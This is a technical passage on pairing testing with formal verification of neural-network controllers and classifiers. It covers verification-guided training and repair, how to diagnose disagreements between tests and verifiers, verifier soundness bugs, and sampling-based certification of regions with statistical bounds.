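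The tester can also stop the solver from returning the same answer twice. *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification* (Spiegelman, Amir and Katz, 2025) does this for image classifiers. Active learning chooses which images a person should label. For each labelled image, Marabou looks for up to ten slightly altered copies that the network misclassifies. Each time it finds one, the next query excludes a small zone around that counterexample. For example, if one input of the counterexample is 0.5, the next query can require that input to be below 0.4999 or above 0.5001. This rules out exact repeats, but the next answer could still be almost identical.

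The altered copies join the training data with the original image's label. Spiegelman and colleagues compared them with copies from a gradient attack, which changes the image in the direction that most increases the network's error. The scores below are accuracies averaged over the labelling rounds and three image collections.

| Rule for choosing images | No altered copies | Copies from gradient attack | Copies from verifier |
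|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.633 | 0.660 | 0.664 |
| BADGE (varied images with large gradients) | 0.642 | 0.669 | 0.679 |
| DFAL (images near the decision boundary) | 0.639 | 0.669 | 0.669 |

Adding altered copies from either the verifier or the gradient attack raised the score by about 0.03 or more. The verifier's copies raised it by at most 0.01 more than the gradient attack's, and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the gradient attack did better with two of the three rules. The verifier's copies were clearly more varied, and Spiegelman and colleagues suspect this explains their advantage.

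The result may not carry over to testing controllers. Copying a label without checking it assumes that a slightly altered image still shows the same thing. A controller's margin can change sign between neighbouring inputs, so the tester must measure it for every counterexample.

### Changing the controller where proofs fail

Unresolved regions can also show a developer where to improve the controller. Most developers verify a controller after training because verification takes a lot of computation. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) instead proposes verifying the controller during each training iteration, so that the results can guide learning.

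Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, train on the regions where proofs fail. They divide the starting states into a grid and compute bounds on where the system could go from each cell after one step, then two, and so on. If a cell's bounds overlap the unsafe set, they train on that cell again. They also retrain on cells whose bounds came close to the unsafe set at earlier steps, because a change that fixes step 20 could break step 10.

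The penalty for a cell depends on how far its bounds overlap. If the controller must avoid positions between a and b, and the bounds on its position run from l to u, the penalty is

max(u − a, 0) · max(b − l, 0).

For a forbidden zone from 4 to 5 and bounds from 3.5 to 4.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. If training brings the upper bound down to 3.9, the penalty drops to zero. The bound can fall because the controller steers further away from the zone or because its behaviour has become easier to bound, and either change helps with the proof.

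If some cells still fail, the method groups them by the kind of violation, such as a collision with a particular obstacle, and trains a separate controller for each group. The starting state determines which controller to use.

Wu and colleagues compared the method with five others that train for safety without using proofs. For each controller, they checked how many time steps it could be proved safe from every allowed starting state. They also simulated runs from ten million sampled starting states.

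| Task | Steps proved, best other method | Steps proved, this method | Controllers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 8 | 80 | 1 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 13 | 50 | 2 |
| Drone in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | 14 | 50 | 4 |
| Drone in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 8 | 50 | 2 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 4 | 15 | not stated |

The new controllers had no failures in any of the simulated runs, which lasted 500 steps, far more than the proofs cover. In lane following, safety came with a lower average reward, 214 compared with more than 300 for the other methods. Rewards in the other tasks were mostly similar. All the proofs concern a neural network that approximates the vehicle's physics, not the physics itself.

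The comparison also shows that failing to prove a region safe is weak evidence that it is dangerous. One of the other controllers for the two-dimensional drone with fixed obstacles was safe for 50 steps from 99.3% of the sampled starts, yet the verifier could not prove any cell safe for that long. Wu and colleagues' algorithm puts such cells in a set called "unsafe", although most of them were unresolved rather than shown to be unsafe.

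Retraining can change the controller everywhere, including where it was already safe. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) avoid this with ReachECO, a method that changes individual actions. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and choose one fixed action in each.

For each time step, ReachECO computes boxes that contain every state the system could reach. When a box could lead to a failure, it looks for another action in that cell that keeps the system safe. If no such action exists, for instance because a car is already going too fast to brake in time, it goes back one step and looks for a change there that keeps the system safe for two steps, and so on. Different repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies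 all the repairs. ReachECO then resumes verification from the earliest step that the changes affect.

In the Car2D task, the original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier could not rule out a collision at the third step. ReachECO took 42 seconds and changed the action in 39 cells, and the controller then passed verification. The simulated runs almost never entered some of those cells. Kresse and colleagues say the repairs there may have removed rare failures or only compensated for loose bounds.

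In a spacecraft docking task, one controller stayed safe in only 76% of simulations started from sampled states in the initial region. After 1.1 hours and changes to 3,309 cells, fewer than one in 100,000 of the total, the verifier proved it safe until docking. Another controller had no failures in simulation but still needed changes in five cells, and a third passed verification without changes.

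The search slows when it has to look many steps back. In a cruise-control task, repair took 163 seconds on average when ReachECO was given only the collision states. When it also stored the states from which it had found a collision to be unavoidable, the average fell to 29 seconds. When it was given the exact set of those states in advance, repair took 3 seconds. All the tasks had few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues call higher dimensions the most important remaining challenge.

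### Which of these methods use active learning

In the strict sense, active learning uses a model fitted to the results so far to choose the next input to test or label. Most studies that pair testing with verification do not do this.

| Study | What decides where to work next | Active learning in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, aircraft advisories | Advisories at a cell's corners, then the verifier's results | No |
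| Corsi and colleagues, shielding | Random samples inside each region | No |
| Wu and colleagues, training on failed regions | Cells that the verifier could not prove safe | No |
| Spiegelman and colleagues, image classifiers | The classifier itself, in all but the random version | Yes, but the verifier only adds examples afterwards |
| Kresse and colleagues, repair | Reachable boxes that could lead to a failure | No |

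The pass/fail classifier of Quindlen and colleagues does meet the strict definition, because they use the classifier fitted so far to choose which simulations to run next. They call their work verification too, but it makes predictions from simulations, and they acknowledge that its accuracy is limited where data are scarce.

None of these studies runs the complete loop, in which a surrogate chooses tests inside the unresolved regions while a verifier keeps shrinking them. The evidence supports individual steps, such as testing corners before calling the verifier. To measure what the surrogate adds, a study would need to compare it with random tests in the same unresolved regions, using the same verifier and total computing time.

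## When samples and verifier disagree

Tests and a verifier sometimes give different results for the same region. The results contradict each other only when a test fails inside a region the verifier has proved safe. Passing tests are compatible with a counterexample elsewhere in the region or a verdict of "unknown". The tester still has to find out why the results differ, because the fault may lie in the controller, the requirement, the model or the verifier.

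### Tests pass, but the verifier finds a counterexample

The tester should start by running the network on the counterexample. If the network really violates the requirement there, the tests may have missed it because the failure is rare, because the system never reaches that input, or because the controller breaks a step-wise rule there without causing harm.

The tester simulates from the counterexample to check for harm. Suppose the rule forbids "forward" whenever an obstacle is less than 1 metre away, and the verifier finds an input where the robot drives forward with an obstacle at 0.9 metres. If the robot moves 0.1 metres per step and turns away at the next step, it gets no closer than 0.8 metres. One safe run doesn't show that the counterexample is harmless, so the tester should also vary the starting state and the sensor noise around it.

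When the counterexample is an observation, the tester first needs a state that produces it. For the lidar robot, this means a room and a position that give all 15 distance readings at once. If the readings jump between 0.2 and 5 metres from one beam to the next, there may be no such room.

Determining whether any trajectory leads to the counterexample is harder. A single trajectory that reaches it proves that it is reachable, but even a million that miss it don't prove that it is unreachable. To prove that, the tester needs a verifier that bounds all the states reachable from the allowed starting states. If the counterexample lies outside these bounds, the modelled system can't reach it. If it lies inside, it may still be unreachable, because the bounds usually include states that the system can't reach.

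The tester can also work backwards from the failure. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) did this for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Most earlier work had checked single outputs of these networks, not whether the aircraft collide. Bak and Tran analysed a simplified closed loop in which the aircraft's states are rounded. The rounding alone might cause a collision, so they made it finer until they found counterexamples that also led to collisions in the original system.

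If the counterexample is unreachable, the tester can shrink the input set to exclude it and verify again. The new proof applies only while the system stays inside the smaller set, and retraining or a new environment could take it outside. If the counterexample is reachable and harmful, the controller has a failure that the tests were too few to find.

### Ordinary runs compared with verification

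*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* directly compares the two methods. Corsi and colleagues used 25 agents from the Jumping World grid task, taking five snapshots from each of five training runs with different random seeds. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and eight inputs: the agent's position, four obstacle sensors and the target's position. The agent's position readings carried noise of up to half a cell in each direction, and the verifier covered the same range. The property required that the agent never move towards a detected obstacle.

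No agent collided in its 500 ordinary episodes, yet the team's verification tool, ProVe, found unsafe inputs for every seed. When the team started new runs from states near those inputs, some of them ended in collisions. The team repeated the comparison on lidar navigation with two training algorithms, PPO and TD3.

| Task and training algorithm | Collisions in ordinary runs | Unsafe share of input domain | Collisions in runs started near unsafe inputs |
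|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping World, PPO | 0% | 0.05–0.09% | 1.1–2.1% |
| Lidar navigation, PPO | 1–2% | 0.8–2.8% | 17–23% |
| Lidar navigation, TD3 | 1–2% | 1.0–6.5% | 12–34% |

The unsafe share, which Corsi and colleagues call the adversarial rate, is a share of volume, while the collision rates come from running the agent, so dividing one by the other gives a meaningless number. The two collision rates can be compared because they differ only in where the runs start. But the higher rate doesn't show how often an agent reaches those states by itself, because the team started the agent there.

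In Jumping World, every unsafe move is a collision. Only about 2% of the runs that started near unsafe inputs collided, probably because either most of those starts were safe or fresh sensor noise shifted the reading away from the unsafe value.

Corsi and colleagues present the comparison as random search against verification and describe the ordinary runs as random samples from the entire state space. That overstates their coverage, since the same number of uniform draws would have included dozens of unsafe inputs. The result is strong evidence against relying on ordinary runs, but it doesn't show that random sampling of the input domain would have failed.

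The agents' reported success rates also fall slightly short of the 95% minimum set for selection, averaging 91 to 94% for four of the five seeds in Jumping World. The unsuccessful runs ended in endless loops instead of collisions. An agent stuck in a loop keeps returning to the same cells, so the number of actions overstates the variety of situations tested.

Difficult starting states, such as those close to an obstacle, don't explain the increase in collisions near a controller's unsafe inputs in the navigation task. Four other controllers collided in only 1 to 3% of runs when started near the first controller's unsafe inputs, compared with 17 to 21% when started near their own.

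Given the result of that control experiment, counterexamples from one controller may be a poor test set for another, even if both learned the same task. In Jumping World, the unsafe inputs also changed between snapshots of the same training run, so rerunning the old failures is not a sufficient test after retraining.

### A test fails in a region proved safe

When a test fails in a region proved safe, the tester should run the network alone on the failing input and check the result against the exact formula given to the verifier. If the network violates the formula, the verdict is wrong, because of either rounding or a fault in the verifier. If the network satisfies the formula, the proof may still be correct. The formula may misstate the requirement that the test checked, or, for a closed-loop property, the verifier's model of the environment may differ from the simulator.

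A reversed inequality can make a verifier search for the wrong behavior. Verifiers usually take a description of a failure and report "proved safe" if no input matches it. The survey by Marzari and colleagues reverses an inequality in its navigation example, where the robot must not choose "forward". The survey defines the outputs to search for as the unsafe ones, but writes the condition as max(left, right) > forward, which describes the safe choice. Given this condition, a verifier would report a violation wherever the robot turned, and would prove "safety" only if the robot never preferred turning. The slip affects only an illustration, but a tester could make the same mistake in a real query. Evaluating the formula on one input known to be safe and one known to be unsafe would expose the error.

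A proof can also rely on a condition that nobody checked. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) describes this problem in two earlier methods for proving that a controller brings a system to rest at a target. The proofs assume that the controller's output at the target keeps the system there. The code for one method always output zero at the target, which is right for a pendulum but wrong for a vehicle that has to steer along a curved path.

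None of the other method's released controllers met the condition. One controls the acceleration of a point mass and should output 0 at the target, but it outputs 0.3733, so the mass accelerates away from the point where it should stay. Running the network once at the target would have revealed the error.

To check the environment model, the tester compares the failed run with the verifier's bounds at every step. Suppose the run first leaves the bounds at step 8, when the simulator puts the vehicle at 12.9 metres and the bounds are 12.0 to 12.6 metres. The model must leave out something that happened between steps 7 and 8, such as wind or a brake delay. If the failed run stays within the bounds, the model is not the problem, and the tester should recheck how the query defines failure.

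Some models differ from the simulator by design. Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition task on drone stability in which a small neural network replaces the equations of motion, as in the proofs by Wu and colleagues.

Rounding can change the verdict only when the margin is very close to zero. Networks often run in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last few digits. If a test gives a margin of −0.0000002, the tester should recompute it in 64-bit arithmetic before concluding that the verifier is wrong. A margin of −0.3 would almost certainly have another cause. The tester can guard against rounding by having the verifier prove a slightly stricter bound, such as a margin of at least 0.001 everywhere.

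Verifiers handle rounding differently. PyRAT's developers say that its bounds remain valid despite rounding, while α,β-CROWN can run in either 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. A correct counterexample may also be reported with the wrong network outputs. In the 2025 competition, some tools submitted counterexamples with outputs that were missing or differed from those of the standard software. The organisers ignored the submitted outputs and recomputed them from the inputs.

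If neither the formula nor rounding explains the failure, the tester can run the verifier on a tiny box around the failing input. Bounds should be nearly exact on such a small region, so a "proved safe" result there would be clear evidence of a fault in the verifier. The tester should then distrust every other proof from that version until its developers find the cause.

### False proofs from real verifiers

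Such faults do occur, and they can go unnoticed for a long time. In the 2023 verification competition, a tool called Marabou reported proofs for every task in a set involving vision transformers, a type of image network. No participant found a counterexample to any of them. The results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of verification tasks with known counterexamples, to catch errors like this. They trained each network to misclassify a few chosen inputs and to classify nearby inputs correctly. They then attacked the networks with several methods, including a gradient attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and kept only the chosen counterexamples that every attack missed. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. If a verifier returns "verified" for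 any of these 206 tasks, that result must be wrong.

Three tools made false claims:

| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | Average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | Average pooling | 7 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | Average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | Average pooling | 4 of 20 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Tanh | 10 of 18 |
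| Marabou, 2023 version | Vision transformer | 19 of 20 |

An average-pooling layer replaces each block of values with its average. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both used the auto_LiRPA library, which assumed that the distance between blocks equals the block size. When the two differed, the library computed wrong bounds without a warning. The developers have since fixed this. Marabou's developers suspect a problem with the external solver Gurobi, but the exact cause is still unknown.

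Because of this shared fault, a tester who checked an α,β-CROWN proof with NeuralSAT would have got the same wrong answer from the same code. A second verifier is a much better check if it computes its bounds independently.

The results are better for the plain ReLU networks that many learned controllers use. Zhou and colleagues planted 137 counterexamples in 16 such networks, some fully connected and some convolutional, and no verifier falsely claimed a proof. But the verifiers found very few of these counterexamples, so nearly all the verdicts must have been "unknown". A verifier that runs out of time makes no false claim, but this is weaker evidence that it is sound than if it had found the counterexample.

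The competitions' 150-point penalty for a false proof works only if someone can show that the answer is wrong. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) introduced a rule that tools must submit their counterexamples, but this doesn't help when every tool misses the counterexample. The 2025 competition therefore also included tasks from SoundnessBench and the SAT ReLU logic puzzles, whose answers the organisers knew in advance.

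A tester should also check what a tool's "safe" verdict guarantees. SobolBox samples the network, and its developer describes its "safe" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. NNV includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. If a test fails in a region that such a method labelled safe, the cause may not be a software fault, because the method never ruled out every failure.

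### The verdict is unknown and every test passes

When the verifier's result is inconclusive and no test has failed, the smallest margin found by testing helps the tester judge whether the verifier's bounds are loose or the tests missed a failure. The true minimum margin lies between the verifier's lower bound and this tested margin.

Suppose the smallest tested margin is 0.3 and the verifier's lower bound is −0.5. If the true minimum is close to 0.3, the bound is too low by about 0.8. If this error shrinks in proportion to the width of the cell, as it did in the earlier two-neuron example, halving every input's range raises the bound to about −0.1, and halving it again raises the bound to about 0.1, which proves the region safe.

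Halving each input's range twice produces 16 cells with two inputs, 4,096 with six, and about 17 billion with 17. If the smallest tested margin were 0.01 instead of 0.3, the tester would need six rounds of halving, which produces 4,096 cells even with two inputs. Even with uneven splitting, finer splits are most promising when there are few inputs and the tested margins are well above zero.

When the verifier returns "unknown", more tests can find a failure or strengthen a statistical claim about how small the unsafe region is, but they can't prove safety. Tests are most useful where the verifier's bounds are worst, so *Two-Stage Learning* searches for counterexamples in the cell with the worst bound during branch and bound. A small cell is much easier to search than the whole input set, and the search can find counterexamples that training missed.

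Results on the counterexamples that Zhou and colleagues hid in networks also suggest that splitting inputs can help a search. In the networks with sigmoid neurons, α,β-CROWN found 4 of the 11 hidden counterexamples when it split the inputs, but none when it split the neurons. Attacks on the unsplit regions had missed all 11.

A stronger solver can tighten the bounds with less splitting. For stability proofs, *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* compared dReal, a general-purpose constraint solver, with an extended version of α,β-CROWN that included tighter straight-line bounds for the derivatives in these proofs. On one two-variable system, dReal took about 11 hours and α,β-CROWN took 4 seconds. On a cart that balances a pole, dReal returned no verdict, while α,β-CROWN finished a proof in 21 hours. An "unknown" from one solver is therefore weak evidence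 that another will also return "unknown".

If none of this works, the tester can try to prove a weaker property. For a drone moving in two dimensions, the same study couldn't prove that the controller would bring the drone to its target from everywhere in the estimated region. It did prove that the drone never leaves a smaller region once inside. This required checking only a very thin band around the smaller region's edge, but still took 58 hours.

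### Three checks on the same controllers

The study trained each controller together with a certificate, a function V that gives every state a number. If V always decreases along the system's motion between an outer level and a small inner level, and no trajectory leaves the allowed box, then every run that starts below the outer level ends below the inner one. The researchers checked their controllers in three ways:

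- **Formal verification** tries to prove these conditions for every state in the region.
- **A gradient attack** searches for a state that violates the conditions.
- **Simulated trajectories** start from random states below the outer level, and the researchers check whether the system settles at its target.

| System | State variables | Formal proof | Gradient attack | Simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
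| Four small systems, such as a pendulum | 2 | Yes | No violation found | All settle |
| Cart and pole | 4 | Yes | No violation found | All settle |
| Three aircraft models, including the 2D drone | 6 | Not for the full region | No violation found | All settle |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | No | Violations found | All settle |

With six variables, the attack and the simulations agree, but the verifier can't confirm their result. Strong gradient attacks missed every hidden counterexample in SoundnessBench, which is a reason for caution here. In the 12-variable task, longer attacks with more restarts often found violations even after extended training to remove them, so a longer attack may find violations when a short one finds none.

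The 12-variable drone also passed more than a million simulated runs. These results are compatible because the attack tests the certificate's condition, while the simulations test whether the system settles. Suppose V takes the values 1.0, 0.7, 0.72, 0.4 and 0.1 along a run. The system is settling, but the small rise from 0.7 to 0.72 violates the condition. A violation shows that this V doesn't prove stability, but the controller may still be stable.

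The same disagreement appeared after the first of two training stages, when the cart-and-pole and 2D drone controllers passed every simulated run but failed both the gradient attack and formal verification. After the second stage, which trained on counterexamples to the certificate's conditions, both controllers passed the attack, and the cart-and-pole controller also passed formal verification.

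Simulations from random starting states may still have missed a small set of states from which the 12-variable drone never settles. A more direct check would be to start simulations from the states where the attack found violations. Any run that failed to settle would show a fault in the controller, but if every run settled, the problem would more likely be in the certificate.

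## Certifying a region by sampling inside it

When a verifier can't prove a region safe, a tester may accept a weaker claim, for example that at least 99% of the region's volume is safe. A few hundred or a few thousand random tests inside the region can support this claim, however large the network is. Some methods use such tests to map all the unsafe inputs in an input set.

### Finding every unsafe input

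A controller fails verification whether it violates the requirement in a tiny part of the input set or across a third of it. To compare or repair controllers, a developer needs the whole set of unsafe inputs. Researchers call the task of finding this set enumeration, or computing the network's preimage (the set of inputs that lead to a given kind of output).

In *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, Marzari describes an exact method that runs a verifier twice on each region, once to look for an unsafe input and once to look for a safe one. If only one search succeeds, every input in the region has the same label. If both succeed, the method halves the region and repeats. On three ACAS Xu networks and four robot-navigation networks, the method had not finished after 24 hours. A version with tighter bounds and parallel computing took between 3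 and 12 hours.

No method is likely to be fast on every network, because counting the unsafe inputs is #P-hard. This means that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network, as the SAT ReLU tasks do. Each clause of the puzzle joins three conditions with "or". If each condition has the value 1 when true and 0 when false, the network computes

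clause value = 1 − ReLU(1 − sum of the three values),

which is 0 when all three conditions are false and 1 otherwise. The network then adds up the clause values. If an output equal to the number of clauses counts as unsafe, every solution of the puzzle is exactly one unsafe input. For the single clause "a or not b or c", only a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 gives 0, so seven of the eight possible inputs are unsafe. Anyone who could count unsafe inputs quickly could therefore count puzzle solutions quickly.

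A list of all unsafe inputs also gives their number, so listing them is at least as hard as counting them. Controllers usually have continuous inputs, so volume replaces the count. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) adds that, unless P = NP, no fast deterministic method can guarantee even an answer within a constant factor of the true value. Practical methods therefore either don't guarantee finding most of the unsafe inputs or accept a small chance of error.

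CountingProVe estimates a lower bound on the share of inputs that are unsafe, with a small chance of error, but doesn't locate those inputs. It repeatedly splits the input set so that sampled failures fall evenly on both sides, keeps one side at random, and counts the unsafe inputs exactly in the small piece that remains. It then doubles the count once for every split and divides by 2^0.02. Each estimate is too high with probability below 2^−0.02, or about 98.6%, so CountingProVe takes the lowest of 350 independent estimates, which is too high with probability below 2^−7, or about 0.8%. For one ACAS Xu network with an unsafe share of 1.43%, it returned a lower bound of 1.32% in about two hours.

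### Proved boxes with PREMAP

PREMAP finds regions in which every input belongs to the target set. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound.

The earlier two-neuron network, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) on the region from 0 to 1, shows the principle. Suppose the target set is every x with f(x) ≥ 0.3, which is the interval from 0.3 to 1. On this region, ReLU(x − 0.5) is at most 0.5x, so

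f(x) ≥ x − 0.5x = 0.5x.

This lower bound reaches 0.3 at x = 0.6, so the interval from 0.6 to 1 must belong to the target set. That interval covers 0.4 / 0.7, or 57%, of the set. After a split at 0.5, neither half contains a kink, so the bounds become exact and the certified parts of the two halves together cover the whole target set.

PREMAP keeps splitting until it has covered a chosen share of the target set. It estimates this share from random samples, because computing the exact volume would be too slow. A sampling error can make it stop too early or too late, but every input in a returned region still belongs to the target set.

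### How many agreeing tests are enough

Sampling methods label a region without proving that the label is correct for every input. A region's purity is the share of its volume for which the label is correct. If a tester labels a region safe but 0.5% of its volume is unsafe, its purity is 99.5%.

Suppose the true safe share of a region is p, and a tester draws n inputs from it independently and uniformly. The probability that all of them pass is pⁿ. If p is below a required purity R, this probability is below Rⁿ. To keep it at or below a small number δ, the tester needs Rⁿ ≤ δ, which gives

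n ≥ ln δ / ln R.

For R = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the right-hand side is 6.908 / 0.01005 = 687.3. If 688 tests all pass, the tester can claim with 99.9% confidence that the region's purity is at least 99%. The same calculation works for a region where every test fails, except that the region is labeled "unsafe".

If the claim must hold for 1,000 regions at once, the tester can divide δ by 1,000. With δ = 0.001, the chance of at least one wrong claim is then at most 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001.

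| Required purity R | Tests for one region | Tests per region for 1,000 regions jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66 | 132 |
| 99% | 688 | 1,375 |
| 99.9% | 6,905 | 13,809 |
| 99.99% | 69,075 | 138,149 |

Raising the confidence by making δ 1,000 times smaller only doubles the number of tests, whereas cutting the impurity to a tenth takes ten times as many. The formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network.

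With R = 0.99, up to 1% of each region's volume may be unsafe. The toy problem's unsafe box covers only 0.2% of the unit square, so the whole square is 99.8% pure. All 688 tests would pass with probability 0.998^688, or about 25%. The tester would then label the entire square safe, and the claim of 99% purity would be correct even though the square contains every unsafe input.

The tester can also replace the threshold of zero with the smallest sampled margin, using a result that Samuel Wilks published in 1942. If the smallest of 688 margins is 0.3, the tester can say with the same confidence that at least 99% of the region has a margin of 0.3 or more.

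The bound doesn't assume that the margin varies smoothly, but it requires uniform, independent samples from a region fixed in advance, so it can't be based on tests that an acquisition rule placed near the predicted boundary.

### ε-ProVe: split, sample and label

The shielding study described earlier used ε-ProVe to find candidate safe regions before running an exact verifier on them. The method works as follows:

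1. Add an output to the network that gives the safety margin as a single number.
2. Take a region, starting with the whole input set, and compute the margin at n random inputs.
3. If every margin is zero or more, label the region safe. If every margin is negative, label it unsafe.
4. If the signs differ, halve the region along one input and return both halves to the list.
5. Stop when the list is empty or the remaining regions have reached a minimum size, and leave those regions unlabelled.

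Marzari and colleagues ran ε-ProVe with R = 0.995 and 3,500 samples per region. They compared the safe share it found with an exact count where possible, and otherwise with an estimate from a million random samples.

| Network | Inputs | Safe regions | Safe share found | Reference | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 335 | 78.5% | 79.1% (exact) | 0.4 s |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 545 | 64.7% | 67.6% (sampled) | 60.6 s |
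| ACAS Xu | 5 | 2,462 | 97.5% | 99.3% (sampled) | 26.9 s |

The exact count for the small network took 234 minutes. The million-sample estimates took 0.6 seconds each, but they don't show where the safe inputs are.

The safe shares are close to the references, but the method's theoretical guarantee of coverage does not explain this. The guarantee requires 1 − R to be smaller than the smallest allowed region's share of the input set's volume. Otherwise, the method could label a region unsafe and miss a small safe region inside it. The experiments allowed at most 18 splits. If this means that the method can halve a region 18 times, the smallest region has 2^−18, or about 0.0004%, of the volume. That is far below 1 − R, which is 0.5%, so the guarantee would not apply.

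### RF-ProVe: find boxes first, then test them

Halving can cut the target set into thousands of fragments. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, introduced RF-ProVe to describe the set with fewer boxes. It grows many decision trees, which split the input set by cutting one input at a time:

1. Draw 20,000 inputs uniformly from the input set and run the network on each to see whether it belongs to the target set.
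2. Grow each tree on a different random resample of these points, choosing cuts that separate target points from the rest. Each tree makes at most five cuts in a row, so it has at most 32 leaves, or final pieces.
3. Turn every leaf that contains only target points into a box, using the cuts that lead to it.
4. Accept the box if it already contains at least n = ln δ / ln R training points. If it contains fewer, draw n new inputs inside it and accept it only if all of them belong to the target set.
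5. Remove boxes that lie entirely inside others, estimate the coverage on fresh samples, and stop once it reaches the chosen level.

The new tests in step 4 matter because a leaf with few training points can look pure by chance. Marzari and colleagues ran the method with and without this filtering step, at a required purity of 99.5%. On a spacecraft-landing task, filtering reduced the boxes' error from 3.54% to 0.3% and their number from 190 to 42. On Dubin's rejoin, an aerospace control task, the error fell from 3.43% to 0.3%. On the cart-pole task, the error was only 0.39% before filtering. Filtering made the runs 1.7 to 3 times as long.

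### How the methods compare

The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares these methods using results from the RF-ProVe experiments. Coverage is the share of the unsafe region's volume that the returned boxes contain, and error is the share of the returned volume that lies outside the unsafe region. The box counts come from the original RF-ProVe paper.

| Task | Method | Boxes | Coverage | Error | Time |
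|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact enumeration | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

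On VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the three approximate methods have nearly the same coverage because they all had a target of 90%, so only their times and numbers of boxes distinguish them. The target was also 90% on Dubin's rejoin, but only RF-ProVe reached it. ε-ProVe ran into memory problems before reaching it. However, ε-ProVe was faster than RF-ProVe on cart-pole (2 seconds versus 4.5) and on the landing task (12 seconds versus 59).

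The survey calls the target set unsafe, but in the experiments it was the set of inputs at which a given action scores highest (for Dubin's rejoin, a given pair of actions). This doesn't affect the speed comparison, because the methods work the same way for any target set. However, a real unsafe region may be much smaller than such a set, so 20,000 initial samples might contain few or no unsafe points.

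PREMAP's zero error is proven, while the other methods' small errors are estimates. A developer choosing where to retrain could easily tolerate an error of 0.3%, but if the boxes marked where a robot may run without a shield, the same error could leave real failures unguarded.

### Count the regions tested, not those returned

ε-ProVe's guarantee must hold for all its labelled regions at once. Marzari and colleagues require

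n ≥ ln(1 − α^(1/m)) / ln R,

where α is the joint confidence. They allow m to be the larger of the number of regions returned as safe and the number returned as unsafe. For small δ = 1 − α, this is almost the same as dividing δ by m.

The proof multiplies together the confidence levels of the returned regions, as if the tester had chosen those regions beforehand. But the method returns a region only after its samples all give the same result, and every region it tests has a chance of passing by luck. The correction therefore has to account for all the regions tested.

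Suppose a tester examines 10,000 separate regions, each with a purity just below 99%, so none should be certified. If the tester expects to return ten regions and corrects for ten, the formula gives 917 tests per region. Each region then has about a 0.0001 probability of passing. On average one region passes, and the chance of at least one false certificate is about 63% instead of the intended 0.1%. Correcting for all 10,000 takes 1,604 tests per region and keeps that chance at or below 0.1%.

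Marzari and colleagues suggest finding m by doubling a guess until it is at least as large as the number of regions returned. In this example, a guess of ten would usually be large enough without doubling, because only about one region passes.

For ε-ProVe, the error is often small. Each halving replaces one region with two, so a run with L final regions has tested 2L − 1 in total. If every final region has a label, the run has tested fewer than 4m regions, and at R = 0.99 another 138 tests per region are enough to compensate. The number tested can exceed m by much more if many final regions cross the safety boundary, because these remain unlabelled and don't count towards m.

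Marzari and colleagues also allow setting m to the maximum possible number of splits, which nearly solves the problem. If ε-ProVe can halve any region up to 18 times, it can test at most 524,287 regions. Covering all of them at R = 0.995 and α = 0.999 takes 4,006 samples per region. The 3,500 used in the experiments are enough for about 41,600 regions. A tester can avoid the problem by fixing a limit on the number of regions beforehand and using that limit as m.

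RF-ProVe's formula for the number of samples per box, n = ln δ / ln R, doesn't correct for the number of boxes. At R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, it requires 1,379 samples per box, or 1.4 million for 1,024 boxes, which is consistent with the total of under 1.5 million new samples that Marzari and colleagues report. A joint guarantee for all 1,024 boxes would take 2,761 samples per box, or 2.8 million in total. The published confidence of 99.9% therefore applies to each box separately, not to the whole collection.

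### Samples that have already chosen the box

Another problem is that step 4 of RF-ProVe skips the new tests when a box has enough training points, so it certifies the box with the same samples that determined its edges. The bound doesn't hold for those samples, because the tree placed its cuts to keep points with the wrong label out of the box.

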